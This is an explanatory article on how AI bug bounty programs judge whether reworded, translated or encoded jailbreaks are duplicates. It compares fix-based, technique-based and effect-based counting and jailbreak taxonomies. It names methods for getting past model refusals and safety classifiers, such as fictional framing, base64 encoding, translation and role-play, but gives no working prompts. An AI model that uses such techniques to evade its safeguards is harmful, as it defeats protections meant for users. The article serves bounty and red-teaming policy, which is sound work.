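# How AI bug bounty programs decide whether a variant jailbreak is a duplicate

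## What is a duplicate report in a bug bounty program?

A bug bounty program is a standing public offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in an organisation's systems. People in the field call these flaws vulnerabilities and the outsiders researchers or hackers, which is a neutral term here. Google opened its program in November 2010, and a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely in Google Search qualifies for $101,010, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic analysis of these programs. The organisation benefits because some people who might have attacked it sell it their discoveries instead, and because outsiders do part of the searching. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI now run bug bounties too.

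AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. A developer may also add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, and a jailbreak then has to get past that too. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for organisations that want such reports, lists "evading safeguards" among the kinds of misuse that a company finds hard to simulate with its own staff. A jailbreak consists mostly of words, so anyone who has one can easily make variants by rewording it, translating it or encoding it differently. Whether a program owes money for every variant depends on what it counts as one finding, and the existing rules on that come from ordinary software.

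Many organisations hire a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti to help run their program. The platform takes in reports and supplies analysts for triage, the first review of a report, which checks validity, severity and whether the issue is already known. Pohekar, who worked as a HackerOne analyst, explains in *The View from the Other Side* that the platform's team validates each report, removes the invalid and duplicate ones, and passes the rest to the vendor, the organisation that owns the system. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company usually trusts the platform's verdict but may check a report again, for example when the impact or severity needs more investigation.

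The vendor's engineers can catch duplicates that a platform analyst misses because they can read the source code. Pohekar points out that the analyst may be opening the application for the first time. The engineers can therefore close a report as a duplicate weeks after it passes triage, when they find that it shares a root cause with an earlier report and that the same fix will resolve both.

### Why programs pay only for new issues

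HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* defines a duplicate as a report of a vulnerability that somebody has already reported. HackerOne recommends that the program link the duplicate to the original report, and the program may let the second researcher read the original. Salesforce, a large business-software vendor, also treats a report as a duplicate if its own staff found the bug first. It pays no bounty for duplicates, according to its *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*.

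Under the first-reporter rule, only the first valid report of an issue earns the reward. The economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* includes this rule. The firm offers its reward to the first outside party that submits the flaw. It repairs the flaw as soon as it learns of it, so a second report gives it nothing more to repair.

Each duplicate also adds to analysts' workload and delays the validation of new findings, according to HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*. The security company Sophos, which runs its own program, reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that AI has made it dramatically harder to filter out duplicate and invalid reports. Sophos points to Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who ended that project's cash rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with worthless AI-written reports. Paying for every duplicate would also encourage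 collusion. The coordination centre CERT/CC says in *Independent Discovery* that it has seen finders tempted by bounties to share a bug with others before reporting it, so that several people could report it and collect a larger total payment.

The rule is still hard on honest researchers, because two people often find the same flaw. CERT/CC gathers several estimates of how often this happens. In one set of 668 Chrome vulnerabilities, independent parties had found 15 (2.25%) more than once. Another study put the yearly rediscovery rate at 11% to 20% for browsers in 2013–2015 and at 22% for Android in 2015–2016. These figures are a decade old and predate capable AI tools for finding flaws, so they are a poor guide to today's rate.

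A second report still has some value. It suggests that the flaw is easy to find, which is a reason to repair it sooner, as Barlow (2025) notes for Intigriti in *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*. Programs seldom pay for that information. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, the second reporter gets two reputation points on the platform if the original report leads to a repair, compared with seven for an ordinary resolved report.

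### The fix test

Two researchers rarely describe a flaw in the same words, and they may have found it on different pages of the same site, so a program needs a way to tell whether they found one flaw or two. Barlow quotes Inti De Ceukelaire, Intigriti's chief hacker officer, who looks to the root cause in the code. A program in doubt should ask whether fixing the first reported flaw would also have fixed the second. If it would, the second report is a duplicate. If the flaws are on two endpoints (addresses at which an application accepts requests) and each endpoint needs its own fix, they count as two findings. Anderson, in *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, gives Intigriti's customers the same rule in almost the same words.

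The result of this fix test depends on which report came first, because the test checks whether fixing the earlier flaw would also fix the later one. Suppose one researcher reports a narrow flaw and a second reports a broader one that includes it. Fixing the narrow flaw may leave most of the broad one in place, in which case the second report counts as new. If the broad report had come first, fixing that flaw would have fixed both, and the narrow report would have been a duplicate. The test also requires someone to know what the fix will be, and the researcher usually doesn't know that when submitting.

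Bugcrowd has turned the same idea into three principles. The first, from its *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, is "Touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug", which means a program should reward any eligible finding that causes it to change something. The second is "Similar != same", where "!=" means "does not equal". A finding that resembles another but requires a separate change is a separate finding. The third is "Many != systemic", which means that many flaws of one type need not share a single cause. Bugcrowd illustrates the principles with three cases.

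In the first case, a researcher reports ten SQL injections, flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through an ordinary input. The program proposes to pay for one and close the other nine as duplicates. Bugcrowd calls this misguided. If the researcher had reported only one, the program would have fixed that one, and at least nine would probably remain, because developers tend to repeat a mistake in different parts of an application and each part needs its own fix. Some of the ten might be true duplicates, but Bugcrowd thinks it is very rare for all of them to be.

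Bugcrowd does not count blocking all ten injections with a web application firewall, a filter that sits in front of the application and blocks suspicious requests, as the fix. If every injection needs a double quotation mark, one firewall rule against that character can stop them all. But researchers regularly find ways around such filters, and the application underneath stays vulnerable, so rewards should depend on the number of repairs to the code.

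The second case concerns fifteen reports of reflected cross-site scripting, in which a page echoes part of a request back to the visitor and an attacker uses the echo to run a script in the visitor's browser. The reports name different pages, but every attack uses one of the same three parameters, the named values at the end of a web address. Bugcrowd would usually pay for three findings and close the other twelve, because it assumes that each parameter is handled by a single function on every page where it appears. An analyst can check this by looking at where the echoed text appears on each page. If two pages handle a parameter of the same name differently, they count as separate findings. There can also be fewer than three findings. If a page prints its own address, any parameter, even an invented one, will carry the attack, so one fix covers them all and earns one reward.

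The third case is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile site gets a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. The usual defence is a secret token that the application requires with each request. Suppose a researcher finds no such token anywhere and files fifty reports, one for each page. In a modern framework, a developer can very often protect the whole application with one change, and in that case Bugcrowd pays for the first report and closes the other forty-nine. Any pages the change misses become new findings. If the application had instead protected forty-five pages and neglected five, each of the five would need its own fix and earn its own reward. Under the fix test, a program can therefore pay more for five gaps in a defence than for the lack of any defence. This is consistent with rewarding each repair, though it would be odd if bounties were meant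 to reflect danger.

### Counting affected places

HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, the documentation for its automated matching tool, defines duplicates as reports of an identical vulnerability at exactly the same endpoint, with the same root cause and the same method of exploitation. In its example, HackerOne treats an SQL injection at the endpoint that serves user records and another at the endpoint that serves orders as two separate instances, even if both have the same root cause, a failure to check input properly.

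Applied literally to Bugcrowd's cases, this definition gives the numbers in the last column below.

| Case | Reports | Findings, counting repairs | Findings, counting affected places |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injections across an application | 10 | usually 10 | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting through three parameters | 15 | usually 3 | 15 |
| Request forgery, no protection on any page | 50 | usually 1 | 50 |
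| Request forgery, five pages out of fifty unprotected | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Counting vulnerable places and counting repairs give the same total when each place needs its own repair, as is normal with SQL injection. The totals differ when one change fixes many places. To count repairs, a program has to understand its own code. It can count places mostly from the reports, but then it risks paying fifty times for one omission.

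HackerOne counts duplicates in more than one way. Its *Report States* also applies the label "Duplicate" to several submissions that a single fix resolves. Its payment rules for systemic issues are a compromise. Under *Detailed Platform Standards*, last revised on this point in January 2026, the program pays the first three reports in full, then gives a one-time discretionary bonus for the rest. In one example, a small application receives seven reports of a flaw that lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request, and three earn the full bounty. In another, a researcher finds four such flaws on a single endpoint of a large application, each in a different parameter and each needing a different line of code. The program pays for all four, though a strict count by endpoint would have had trouble telling them apart.

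Under the same standards, a later report loses value if finding the new instance "becomes trivial once the pattern from an earlier report is known". This criterion depends on how much the second researcher had to discover, regardless of the number of repairs or endpoints. Programs may opt out of the standards or publish exceptions, so the standards don't bind every program on the platform.

For widespread flaws, Anderson's advice in Intigriti's approach is to temporarily take the whole class of flaw out of scope, fix it, and then invite reports again. The program should treat reports that arrived before it announced the scope change as valid and unique under the ordinary guidelines, so that researchers don't lose a reward merely because many similar reports turned out to be possible.

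The difference affects how much researchers are paid. In *Feedback on Duplicate Report Merging and Fair Bounty Consideration for High-Effort Findings*, a post on the forum of the software company Elastic, a researcher describes how more than 55 reports were merged into one. The researcher accepts that programs have to consolidate duplicates but objects that the merger ignored the work of testing many endpoints by different methods. This is one party's account of one dispute, but the grievance is easy to understand because effort grows with the number of places tested, and the fix test doesn't take that effort into account.

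The CVE Program runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities and gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign identifiers should give separate ones to vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable", and a single one if it is unclear whether they are. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get one identifier. The rules also come close to Bugcrowd's view of firewalls, because the ability to get around an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability in its own right. A catalogue can merge doubtful cases more easily than a bounty program can, because nobody loses a reward.

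Neither way of counting accounts for time. Barlow calls a flaw that returns after its repair a "repeat", and Intigriti finds that on average 3% of submissions concern flaws that have reappeared. HackerOne goes further and treats any way around a completed repair as a new vulnerability. In its example, a program blocks a cross-site scripting attack with a firewall rule, leaves the code unchanged, and closes the report. The researcher returns with a different payload (the specific input that triggers the flaw), and the program pays the same bounty again. If the researcher had known of that payload at the start, HackerOne would have expected it in the first report, where it might have earned a bonus.

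## Why is the usual duplicate test hard to apply to jailbreaks?

Counting repairs and counting affected places both depend on knowing where in the software a flaw is. If the flaw crashes the program, a tool can often locate it automatically. The automated bug-finding system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) gives each crash an objective signature, the source file and line number where the program failed, and treats two submissions with the same signature as duplicates. Because one underlying flaw can produce several signatures, the system also passes pairs of crash reports to three language models and marks them as duplicates if at least two judge them redundant.

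When a model is jailbroken, its software runs normally and produces fluent text that the developer didn't want, so there is no crash or failing line of code to record.

### What could replace the root cause

A language model computes its answers from billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets their values and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The parameters involved in a refusal also contribute to harmless answers, and an engineer can't trace a missing refusal to a faulty line of code.

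The endpoint is no more useful, because most jailbreaks of a chatbot arrive through the same text box and the endpoint nearly always matches. Nobody can locate the root cause, so HackerOne's matching tool would have only the method of exploitation left to compare, and that is the easiest part for a researcher to disguise by rewording.

A program might look for the cause in the model's training instead. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three general weaknesses. Mismatched generalization means the model can handle kinds of input, such as an unusual encoding, that its safety training didn't cover. Competing objectives means the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Lack of robustness means small changes to an input can change the outcome. These categories help explain why jailbreaks work,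 but they are too broad for a bounty, because a program that treated them as root causes would pay three rewards and then close every later report as a duplicate.

The training recipe, meaning the data and settings used to produce a model, looks like a more precise candidate for the cause of a jailbreak. But the title *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. If two models from the same recipe fail on different jailbreaks, the recipe alone can't explain a particular jailbreak.

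The effect of a repair is also harder to predict. A developer can retrain the model on examples of the request and the refusal it wants, change the standing instructions placed before every conversation, or update a safety classifier. When a programmer corrects a shared function, they can look up which pages use it and so predict what the correction will fix. A developer can't look up which rewordings a retrained model will refuse and has to try them, so the fix test gives no answer until after the repair.

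One report also doesn't usually lead to one fix. A developer is unlikely to retrain a large model because of a single jailbreak, and would more likely collect many examples and train on them together. Suppose twenty people each report a different jailbreak, and the retrained model resists all twenty. Bugcrowd's principle is that a program should pay for any finding that makes it change something. That could justify one reward, because there was one training run, or twenty, because every report contributed an example.

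### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

When Google extended its bug bounties to generative AI in October 2023, its published criteria put jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope. The only reason Google (2023) gave was that its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting problems with content.

In late 2024, Google wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it had received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one in six reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to make a mitigation, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty program. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so these figures are poor evidence of how jailbreak reports would have fared.

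Google gave three reasons for the exclusion:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- It is hard to deduplicate jailbreaks and to write specific rules on duplicates that respect Google's "first reporter wins" approach.
- Any particular model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and mitigating them all may be infeasible.

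The last two reasons make each other worse. If the supply of variants is endless, a program that pays for each one as a separate finding will never stop paying. If it treats them all as symptoms of one weakness, it pays only the first reporter. In ordinary software, a completed repair closes the original report, and anything that still works afterwards can count as new. If no repair is ever complete, a program has no obvious date on which to close the original report.

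Google's AI criteria were then part of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which let the reward panel decide that one report contains several bugs, or that several reports are so closely related that they deserve a single reward. A panel can use that discretion on jailbreaks as easily as on anything else. But Google said it found specific rules hard to write, and without them researchers can't predict before submitting how the panel will count their findings.

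The same rules distinguish a security vulnerability, "where an identified loophole requires a fix", from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a product feature. Google usually responds to an abuse risk by keeping the feature and adding protections that limit its exploitation at scale. Many jailbreaks look more like abuse risks because they exploit the model's ability to follow varied and unusual instructions, which the developer can't remove without spoiling the product.

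Google had trouble reproducing reports about its AI products, even well-written ones with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input. A problem may disappear and return as the fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a finished model) changes. Even with the same model and configuration, an input may produce the reported response only sometimes. Google's staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour "just happens about once every hundred times".

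A jailbreak that rarely works can take many attempts to reproduce. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that an analyst sees no success in *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is still about 61% after 50 attempts, and the analyst needs roughly 300 to bring it down to 5%. To compare two reports, the analyst may have to repeat this process for each one.

Software that judges whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded can also introduce errors. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports an audit of twelve models in which human annotators agreed with only about 58% to 60% of an automated judge's verdicts that a model was vulnerable, depending on the collection of jailbreaks used. That judge was built for research, not for bounty triage, but a bounty program that automated this step would need to check for the same fault.

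Google planned to give grants to specific researchers to study some of the problems it had excluded from its bounty program, including jailbreaks. It hoped to learn how to classify their impact and identify duplicates. Grants suit this purpose because Google can fund research without deciding who reported a jailbreak first.

### The decision of October 2025 and its aftermath

In October 2025 Google moved its AI rewards into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program and again excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's explanation that such a program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google said the program's main goal was to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse issues and to reward them promptly. It asked people to report jailbreaks through the feedback function inside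 each product instead, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Two Google executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), gave a more technical reason in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. They wrote that in-product feedback captures the model version and the user's context, which the company's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". This data helps with the reproduction problem, and Google had said a year earlier that it would look for ways to collect it. The explanation is also consistent with the difficulty of applying the fix test, because Google expects to repair the behaviour by training the whole model rather than patching each report separately.

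None of these explanations involves deduplication. Google may have made no progress on it, or may have decided that it no longer mattered. The decision avoids the problem without solving it, because Google doesn't need to determine who reported a jailbreak first when reports go to a feedback channel that pays nothing.

Google was willing to pay for other kinds of AI flaws. It had awarded more than $430,000 for AI-related issues by then, and a single report could now earn up to $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Eligible flaws include attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data. An analyst can examine an affected account and trace the access that allowed the attack, but a jailbreak in the reporter's own session gives the analyst nothing comparable to examine.

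Google's 2026 announcements give no sign of a reversal. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, published in March 2026, describes the launch of the AI program but mentions neither the jailbreak grants nor a wider scope. Google staff members Kotheimer and Di Bartolo still described a program for security vulnerabilities and specific abuse risks in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, their abstract for DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference held in 2026.

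According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software program on October 1, 2026, because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid. The pause concerns reports that people write with AI, not reports of flaws in AI systems, which Google handles in a separate program.

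Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level. Google doesn't connect this increase to jailbreaks, but having more duplicates to handle makes it less attractive to open a category in which nobody has a clear rule for recognising them.

### Is a safety classifier a firewall or the product?

A developer can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line in the model, but it can update its safety classifier. Whether that update counts as a repair depends on how one views the classifier. Bugcrowd does not count a firewall rule as a single fix for many SQL injections. This may be a precedent, because a classifier also screens traffic without changing the model behind it.

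Suppose a researcher translates one jailbreak into twelve languages and files twelve reports. The developer's first classifier update blocks nine of the translations, and a second update blocks the other three. If the developer switches the classifier off, the model still answers in all twelve languages.

If the classifier is treated like a firewall, neither update counts as a repair, and the program has to ask how many repairs the model itself needs. The twelve reports would be one finding if a single round of retraining made the model refuse in every language, but twelve if each language needed its own training. If the developer never retrains the model, nobody learns which count is right. The CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection techniques would even support paying nothing for the reports.

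If the classifier is the product being tested, each update to it is a fix. Under the fix test, the nine translations that the first update blocked are then one finding, and the three that needed a second update are another.

The argument for treating the classifier as a firewall is the same as Bugcrowd's. Anyone who gets past the classifier reaches a model that will still answer. A classifier that has to recognise endless rewordings also seems at least as easy to get around as a rule against quotation marks.

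But Bugcrowd's argument holds only if a better repair is available. A developer can rewrite the code behind an SQL injection so that it no longer treats user input as a command, which makes the application safe without the firewall. Nobody has an equivalent repair for a language model, and Google doubts that full mitigation is feasible. A program that didn't count classifier updates as repairs might therefore wait indefinitely for one that qualified.

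Some programs have in effect treated the safeguard as the product. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes two that Anthropic ran, in August 2024 and May 2025, with rewards of up to $15,000 and $25,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Researchers could earn the reward by defeating Anthropic's protections, without identifying a fault in the model. Because each jailbreak had to be novel, Anthropic still had to decide when two were the same.

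Google's abuse rules could support either view. They excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but accepted attacks that reliably cause "a misclassification in a security control" and can be exploited for malicious use. A safety classifier is arguably a security control, and a jailbreak that gets past it causes a misclassification. The specific exclusion of jailbreaks presumably takes priority, but then Google would pay for a misclassification in one security control and not for the same kind of error in another.

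Treating the classifier as the product seems better where the developer relies on it as a main defence, because the program can at least count repairs. The weakness is that the developer decides how broad each update is, and so how much it owes. It would owe one reward if a single broad update blocked all twelve translations, but twelve if it blocked each one separately, which would probably protect users less well.

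## Is the unit a prompt, a technique or an effect?

A program that counts fixes has to wait for the developer to make one. It could instead count prompts, techniques or the model's answers, all of which an analyst can see in the report on the day it arrives.

Under an instance-level rule, a program counts each distinct prompt as a separate finding. Under a technique-level rule, it counts all prompts that use the same method as one finding. Under an effect-level rule, it pays for a defined result, such as answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions, whatever the method.

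### Six reports under three rules

Suppose a program receives six reports. In report A, the prompt puts a forbidden request inside a piece of fiction, and the model answers it. B paraphrases A's prompt, C translates it, and D puts it in a different encoding. E uses A's fictional frame to ask about another forbidden subject. F sends A's exact prompt to another vendor's model.

The number of findings depends on some assumptions:

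- The reports arrive in alphabetical order from six different researchers, nobody knew of A beforehand, and the first-reporter rule applies.
- Every report works reliably and shows an answer on one subject only.
- B, C and D concern the same model and subject as A, and they still need the fictional frame to work.
- E concerns the same model as A, and the program accepts reports about both vendors' models.

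| Rule | A report is new if it has | New reports | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level, by text | a text that no earlier report used | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| Instance-level, by text and model | a new text or a new model | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| Technique-level, broad | a new main method | A | 1 |
| Technique-level, narrow | any new method, including encoding and translation | A, C, D | 3 |
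| Technique-level, very narrow | any new method, including rewording | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| Effect-level, by subject | an answer on a new subject | A, E | 2 |
| Effect-level, by subject and model | an answer on a new subject or from a new model | A, E, F | 3 |
| Effect-level, fixed set | answers on all of ten set subjects | none | 0 |

The program owes between zero and six rewards, depending on the rule. Choosing between versions of one rule can matter as much as choosing between rules, since a program that judges duplicates by technique might pay once or four times.

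An instance-level rule is the easiest to apply, because an analyst can compare two texts without understanding why either works, but it is also the easiest to exploit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who attack language models. One described a spreadsheet that crossed 10 to 20 kinds of attack with sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age. The interviewee named seven attributes, so the sheet would hold 70 to 140 combinations. This is a sensible way to test a model thoroughly, but an instance-level program would have to treat every successful combination as a separate finding.

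Some bug bounty programs for ordinary software already apply something close to a technique-level rule. *Bug Bounty*, the policy of the data-analytics company Dune, typically treats a report as part of an earlier issue if it uses "a similar technique with minor variations". It does the same for a way around an incomplete fix, which HackerOne's standards would count as a new vulnerability. A jailbreak program that copied Dune's clause would still have to decide whether translating a prompt is a minor variation.

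The six reports all use A's frame, so they don't show the main weakness of an effect-level rule. Suppose a seventh researcher gets the same answer from the same model by a completely different method. A program that pays once per subject would close this report as a duplicate, even though training the model to resist A's frame might not have protected it against the new method. A program can avoid this by paying for each new method that reaches the result, but then it also needs a technique-level rule. Even programs that pay by effect can need one. For example, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as "a generalized technique".

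F matters only to a program that covers several vendors. If each vendor runs its own program, the first vendor has no reason to pay for F, and the second would receive it as an original report.

### 0DIN's taxonomy

0DIN, a program Mozilla founded in 2024, buys reports about commonly used generative AI models and applications, whoever makes them. It has also published a classification of jailbreaks by method.

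0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* has three levels. A category is a broad group of related approaches, a strategy is a general plan of attack, and a technique is the specific method that carries out the plan. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* asks researchers to put the strategy in a report's title and the technique in its summary. An analyst comparing two reports can therefore see which strategy and technique each researcher believed they had used.

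0DIN took this structure from Inie and colleagues, who had a different purpose, which was to understand how and why people attack language models. In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, they interviewed 28 people, starting with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asking each to suggest others. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video and marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags. Three researchers annotated 15 of the interviews, five of them jointly, and discussed their differences. The lead author annotated the remaining 13 alone.

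Inie and colleagues derived 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interview passages about methods, and grouped them into five categories: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. The technique names are mostly the interviewees' own words, while the researchers named the strategies and categories. They offered the list as a starting point for classifying attacks. They don't claim it is exhaustive, and they expected many entries to go out of date.

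The list works well as a description of what people do, but it has problems as a way to count findings because the techniques differ so much in breadth. Two common text encodings have separate entries, although people use them in the same way, while "Scenarios" is a single entry that covers a gladiator fight, an emergency and a pretended training session. A program that paid once per technique would pay twice for one prompt in two encodings, but only once for two inventive stories with nothing in common. Asking the model to generate its response again is also on the list, so a program that applied the list literally could count an unchanged prompt as a new finding. One technique appears under two strategies, so the list has 35 entries but 34 different names.

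Report A is hard to classify. Depending on the details, its fictional frame could be a scenario, a persona, a change of genre or the redirection of an existing story. Each of these falls under a different strategy, and the four strategies are split between two categories.

### Would 0DIN count the variants as new?

0DIN's quick-start guide gives three examples of techniques: hiding intent with base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), wrapping a request in a fictional scenario, and exploiting "multi-language context switching". If 0DIN counted each technique as a separate finding, D could be new because it adds an encoding to A's frame. C could also be new, but this is less certain because switching languages within a conversation differs from translating a whole prompt. The guide doesn't mention paraphrase, but Inie and colleagues list "synonymous language"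 as a technique, so B could arguably be new too.

This is only an inference from how 0DIN classifies attacks. The October 2, 2026 version of its terms requires a bug to be "original and previously unreported". The clause on duplicates covers how researchers share a reward but doesn't mention the taxonomy. Elsewhere 0DIN describes the taxonomy as "a shared vocabulary to describe and compare attacks", which is a more modest purpose than deciding who gets paid. The documents also aren't fully consistent with each other. The guide lists prompt injection, context manipulation and output hijacking as examples of strategies, but only prompt injection is among the 12 strategies in the 2023 study.

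0DIN's published findings are better evidence of what it accepts. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Show Character Role-Playing" Tactic* and *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hostage Screenplay" Tactic* both describe role-play in a fictional setting, yet each has its own case number. Evidently, 0DIN did not treat them as one finding just because they use fiction in the same broad way. This counts against the broadest technique-level rule in the table, although the two reports may differ far more than A and B do.

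Two other entries support the same conclusion. 0DIN published *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Essay Title" Tactic* and *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Fictional API Detection" Tactic* as separate cases, even though they share a disclosure date in March 2025 and a credited researcher. Both are in 0DIN's fictionalizing category, but under different strategies.

These entries can't show how similar two jailbreaks must be for 0DIN to reject one as a duplicate. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 findings, and 0DIN withholds another 790 for paying customers. A researcher would need to see the reports rejected as duplicates, which presumably appear in neither group.

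### Other subjects and other models

The evidence about E and F is clearer. In the "Essay Title" entry, 0DIN recorded seven models from six vendors as one finding with one case number, so F would probably count as part of A, not as a new finding.

E raises a question of eligibility. Eddings (2026) announced in *0DIN Expands* that every report of this kind must show that the jailbreak works on at least two of the subjects 0DIN tests. Eddings explained that a jailbreak limited to one subject probably exploits "a narrow gap in a specific fine-tuning decision", while one that works on several suggests a deeper weakness in the model's safety training.

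Under this requirement, neither A nor E would qualify alone, because each shows an answer on only one subject. A researcher who tried the frame on both subjects could submit one eligible report, provided that 0DIN tests for both. If two researchers tried one subject each, neither would have an eligible report, even though their combined results contain the evidence 0DIN asks for.

0DIN also uses the number of subjects and models to measure severity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

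JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT ("retargetability") is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, or zero if it can't be adapted to a second subject. FD ("fidelity") is the average quality of the forbidden answers.

Suppose 0DIN tests five vendors, ten models and five subjects, and the answers have an average quality of 80%. If A works on one model and one subject, its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.24) = 3.05. If the researcher adds the result in E, RT rises from 0 to 0.4 and the score rises to 4.25. If the researcher also adds the result in F, the jailbreak affects two vendors and two models, and the score rises to 4.9.

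This seems better than calling E and F either new findings or worthless duplicates. They show how far A reaches, and the program can raise A's score to reflect that without counting more findings. The method works best when one researcher does all the testing. If A, E and F come from three people, the program still has to decide whose report benefits from the higher score.

### The Sapienza taxonomy

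0DIN's taxonomy is one of several, and a program that used another would get different answers for B, C and D. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed taxonomy, with 50 techniques in seven families. Researchers at Sapienza University of Rome built it from the classifications in earlier research, merging those that overlapped, and revised it after watching people attack a model.

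The 48 master's students recruited for the study each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included getting biased answers from the model and making it reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of about three adversarial prompts each. Only 185 of the attacks succeeded.

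The seven families, with the number of conversations in which each appeared, were as follows.

| Family | Conversations | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning (misleading the model through the conversation itself) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
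| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |

A belongs to the family of fictional scenarios. The methods that turn A into B, C and D all belong to another family, encoding and obfuscation. That family includes paraphrase, as a form of "semantic rewriting", and Base64 and low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), as "linguistic encoding". A program that counted new families could treat the first variant to arrive as new and the other two as repeats. B arrives first, so the person who only reworded A would earn the reward.

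At a finer level, the answer depends on the version of the paper. The 2025 preprint describes low-resource languages and encodings together, as forms of one technique. In the July 2026 version, *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) keep both under the same heading but say that they treat low-resource languages separately. If C is in such a language, a program might merge C and D under the preprint's wording but separate them under the 2026 wording. A translation into a major language such as French doesn't clearly fit either description.

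Changes like this are normal in research, where a better description can replace a worse one. A bounty program that relied on an outside taxonomy would have to specify which edition applied on the day a report arrived. Otherwise, a revision could change who was owed money.

Giarrusso and colleagues labelled the conversations by hand. Neither the preprint nor the published paper reports how often annotators working separately chose the same labels, so it is hard to know whether two analysts would put the same report under the same technique. The researchers acknowledge that some of the boundaries are blurred. They note, for example, that one well-known attack in the goal-conflict family also overlaps with cognitive overload.

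They did compare their labels with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They took 91 successful conversations, removed the model's final reply from each, and asked GPT-5 to name the techniques. They calculated recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also found. Adding the taxonomy to GPT-5's instructions raised average recall from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for techniques at the second level, and from 0.17 to 0.23 for those at the third.

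Even when given the definitions, GPT-5 missed about three quarters or more of the human labels. This result covers only one model from 2025, and it is weak evidence about people, because two trained analysts might agree much more often. It also doesn't show whether software can match reports by other means, such as automatic clustering. But it is a reason not to assume that a list of definitions makes the labels obvious.

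### Reports that combine techniques

A technique-level rule is simplest if each jailbreak uses one technique, but most jailbreaks combine several. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave most conversations more than one label. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, so the average conversation drew on about 1.7 families. Presenting a request in a harmless-looking context was the technique that most often appeared alone, in 51 conversations, but it appeared 240 times combined with other techniques. Role-play appeared in 331 combined attacks.

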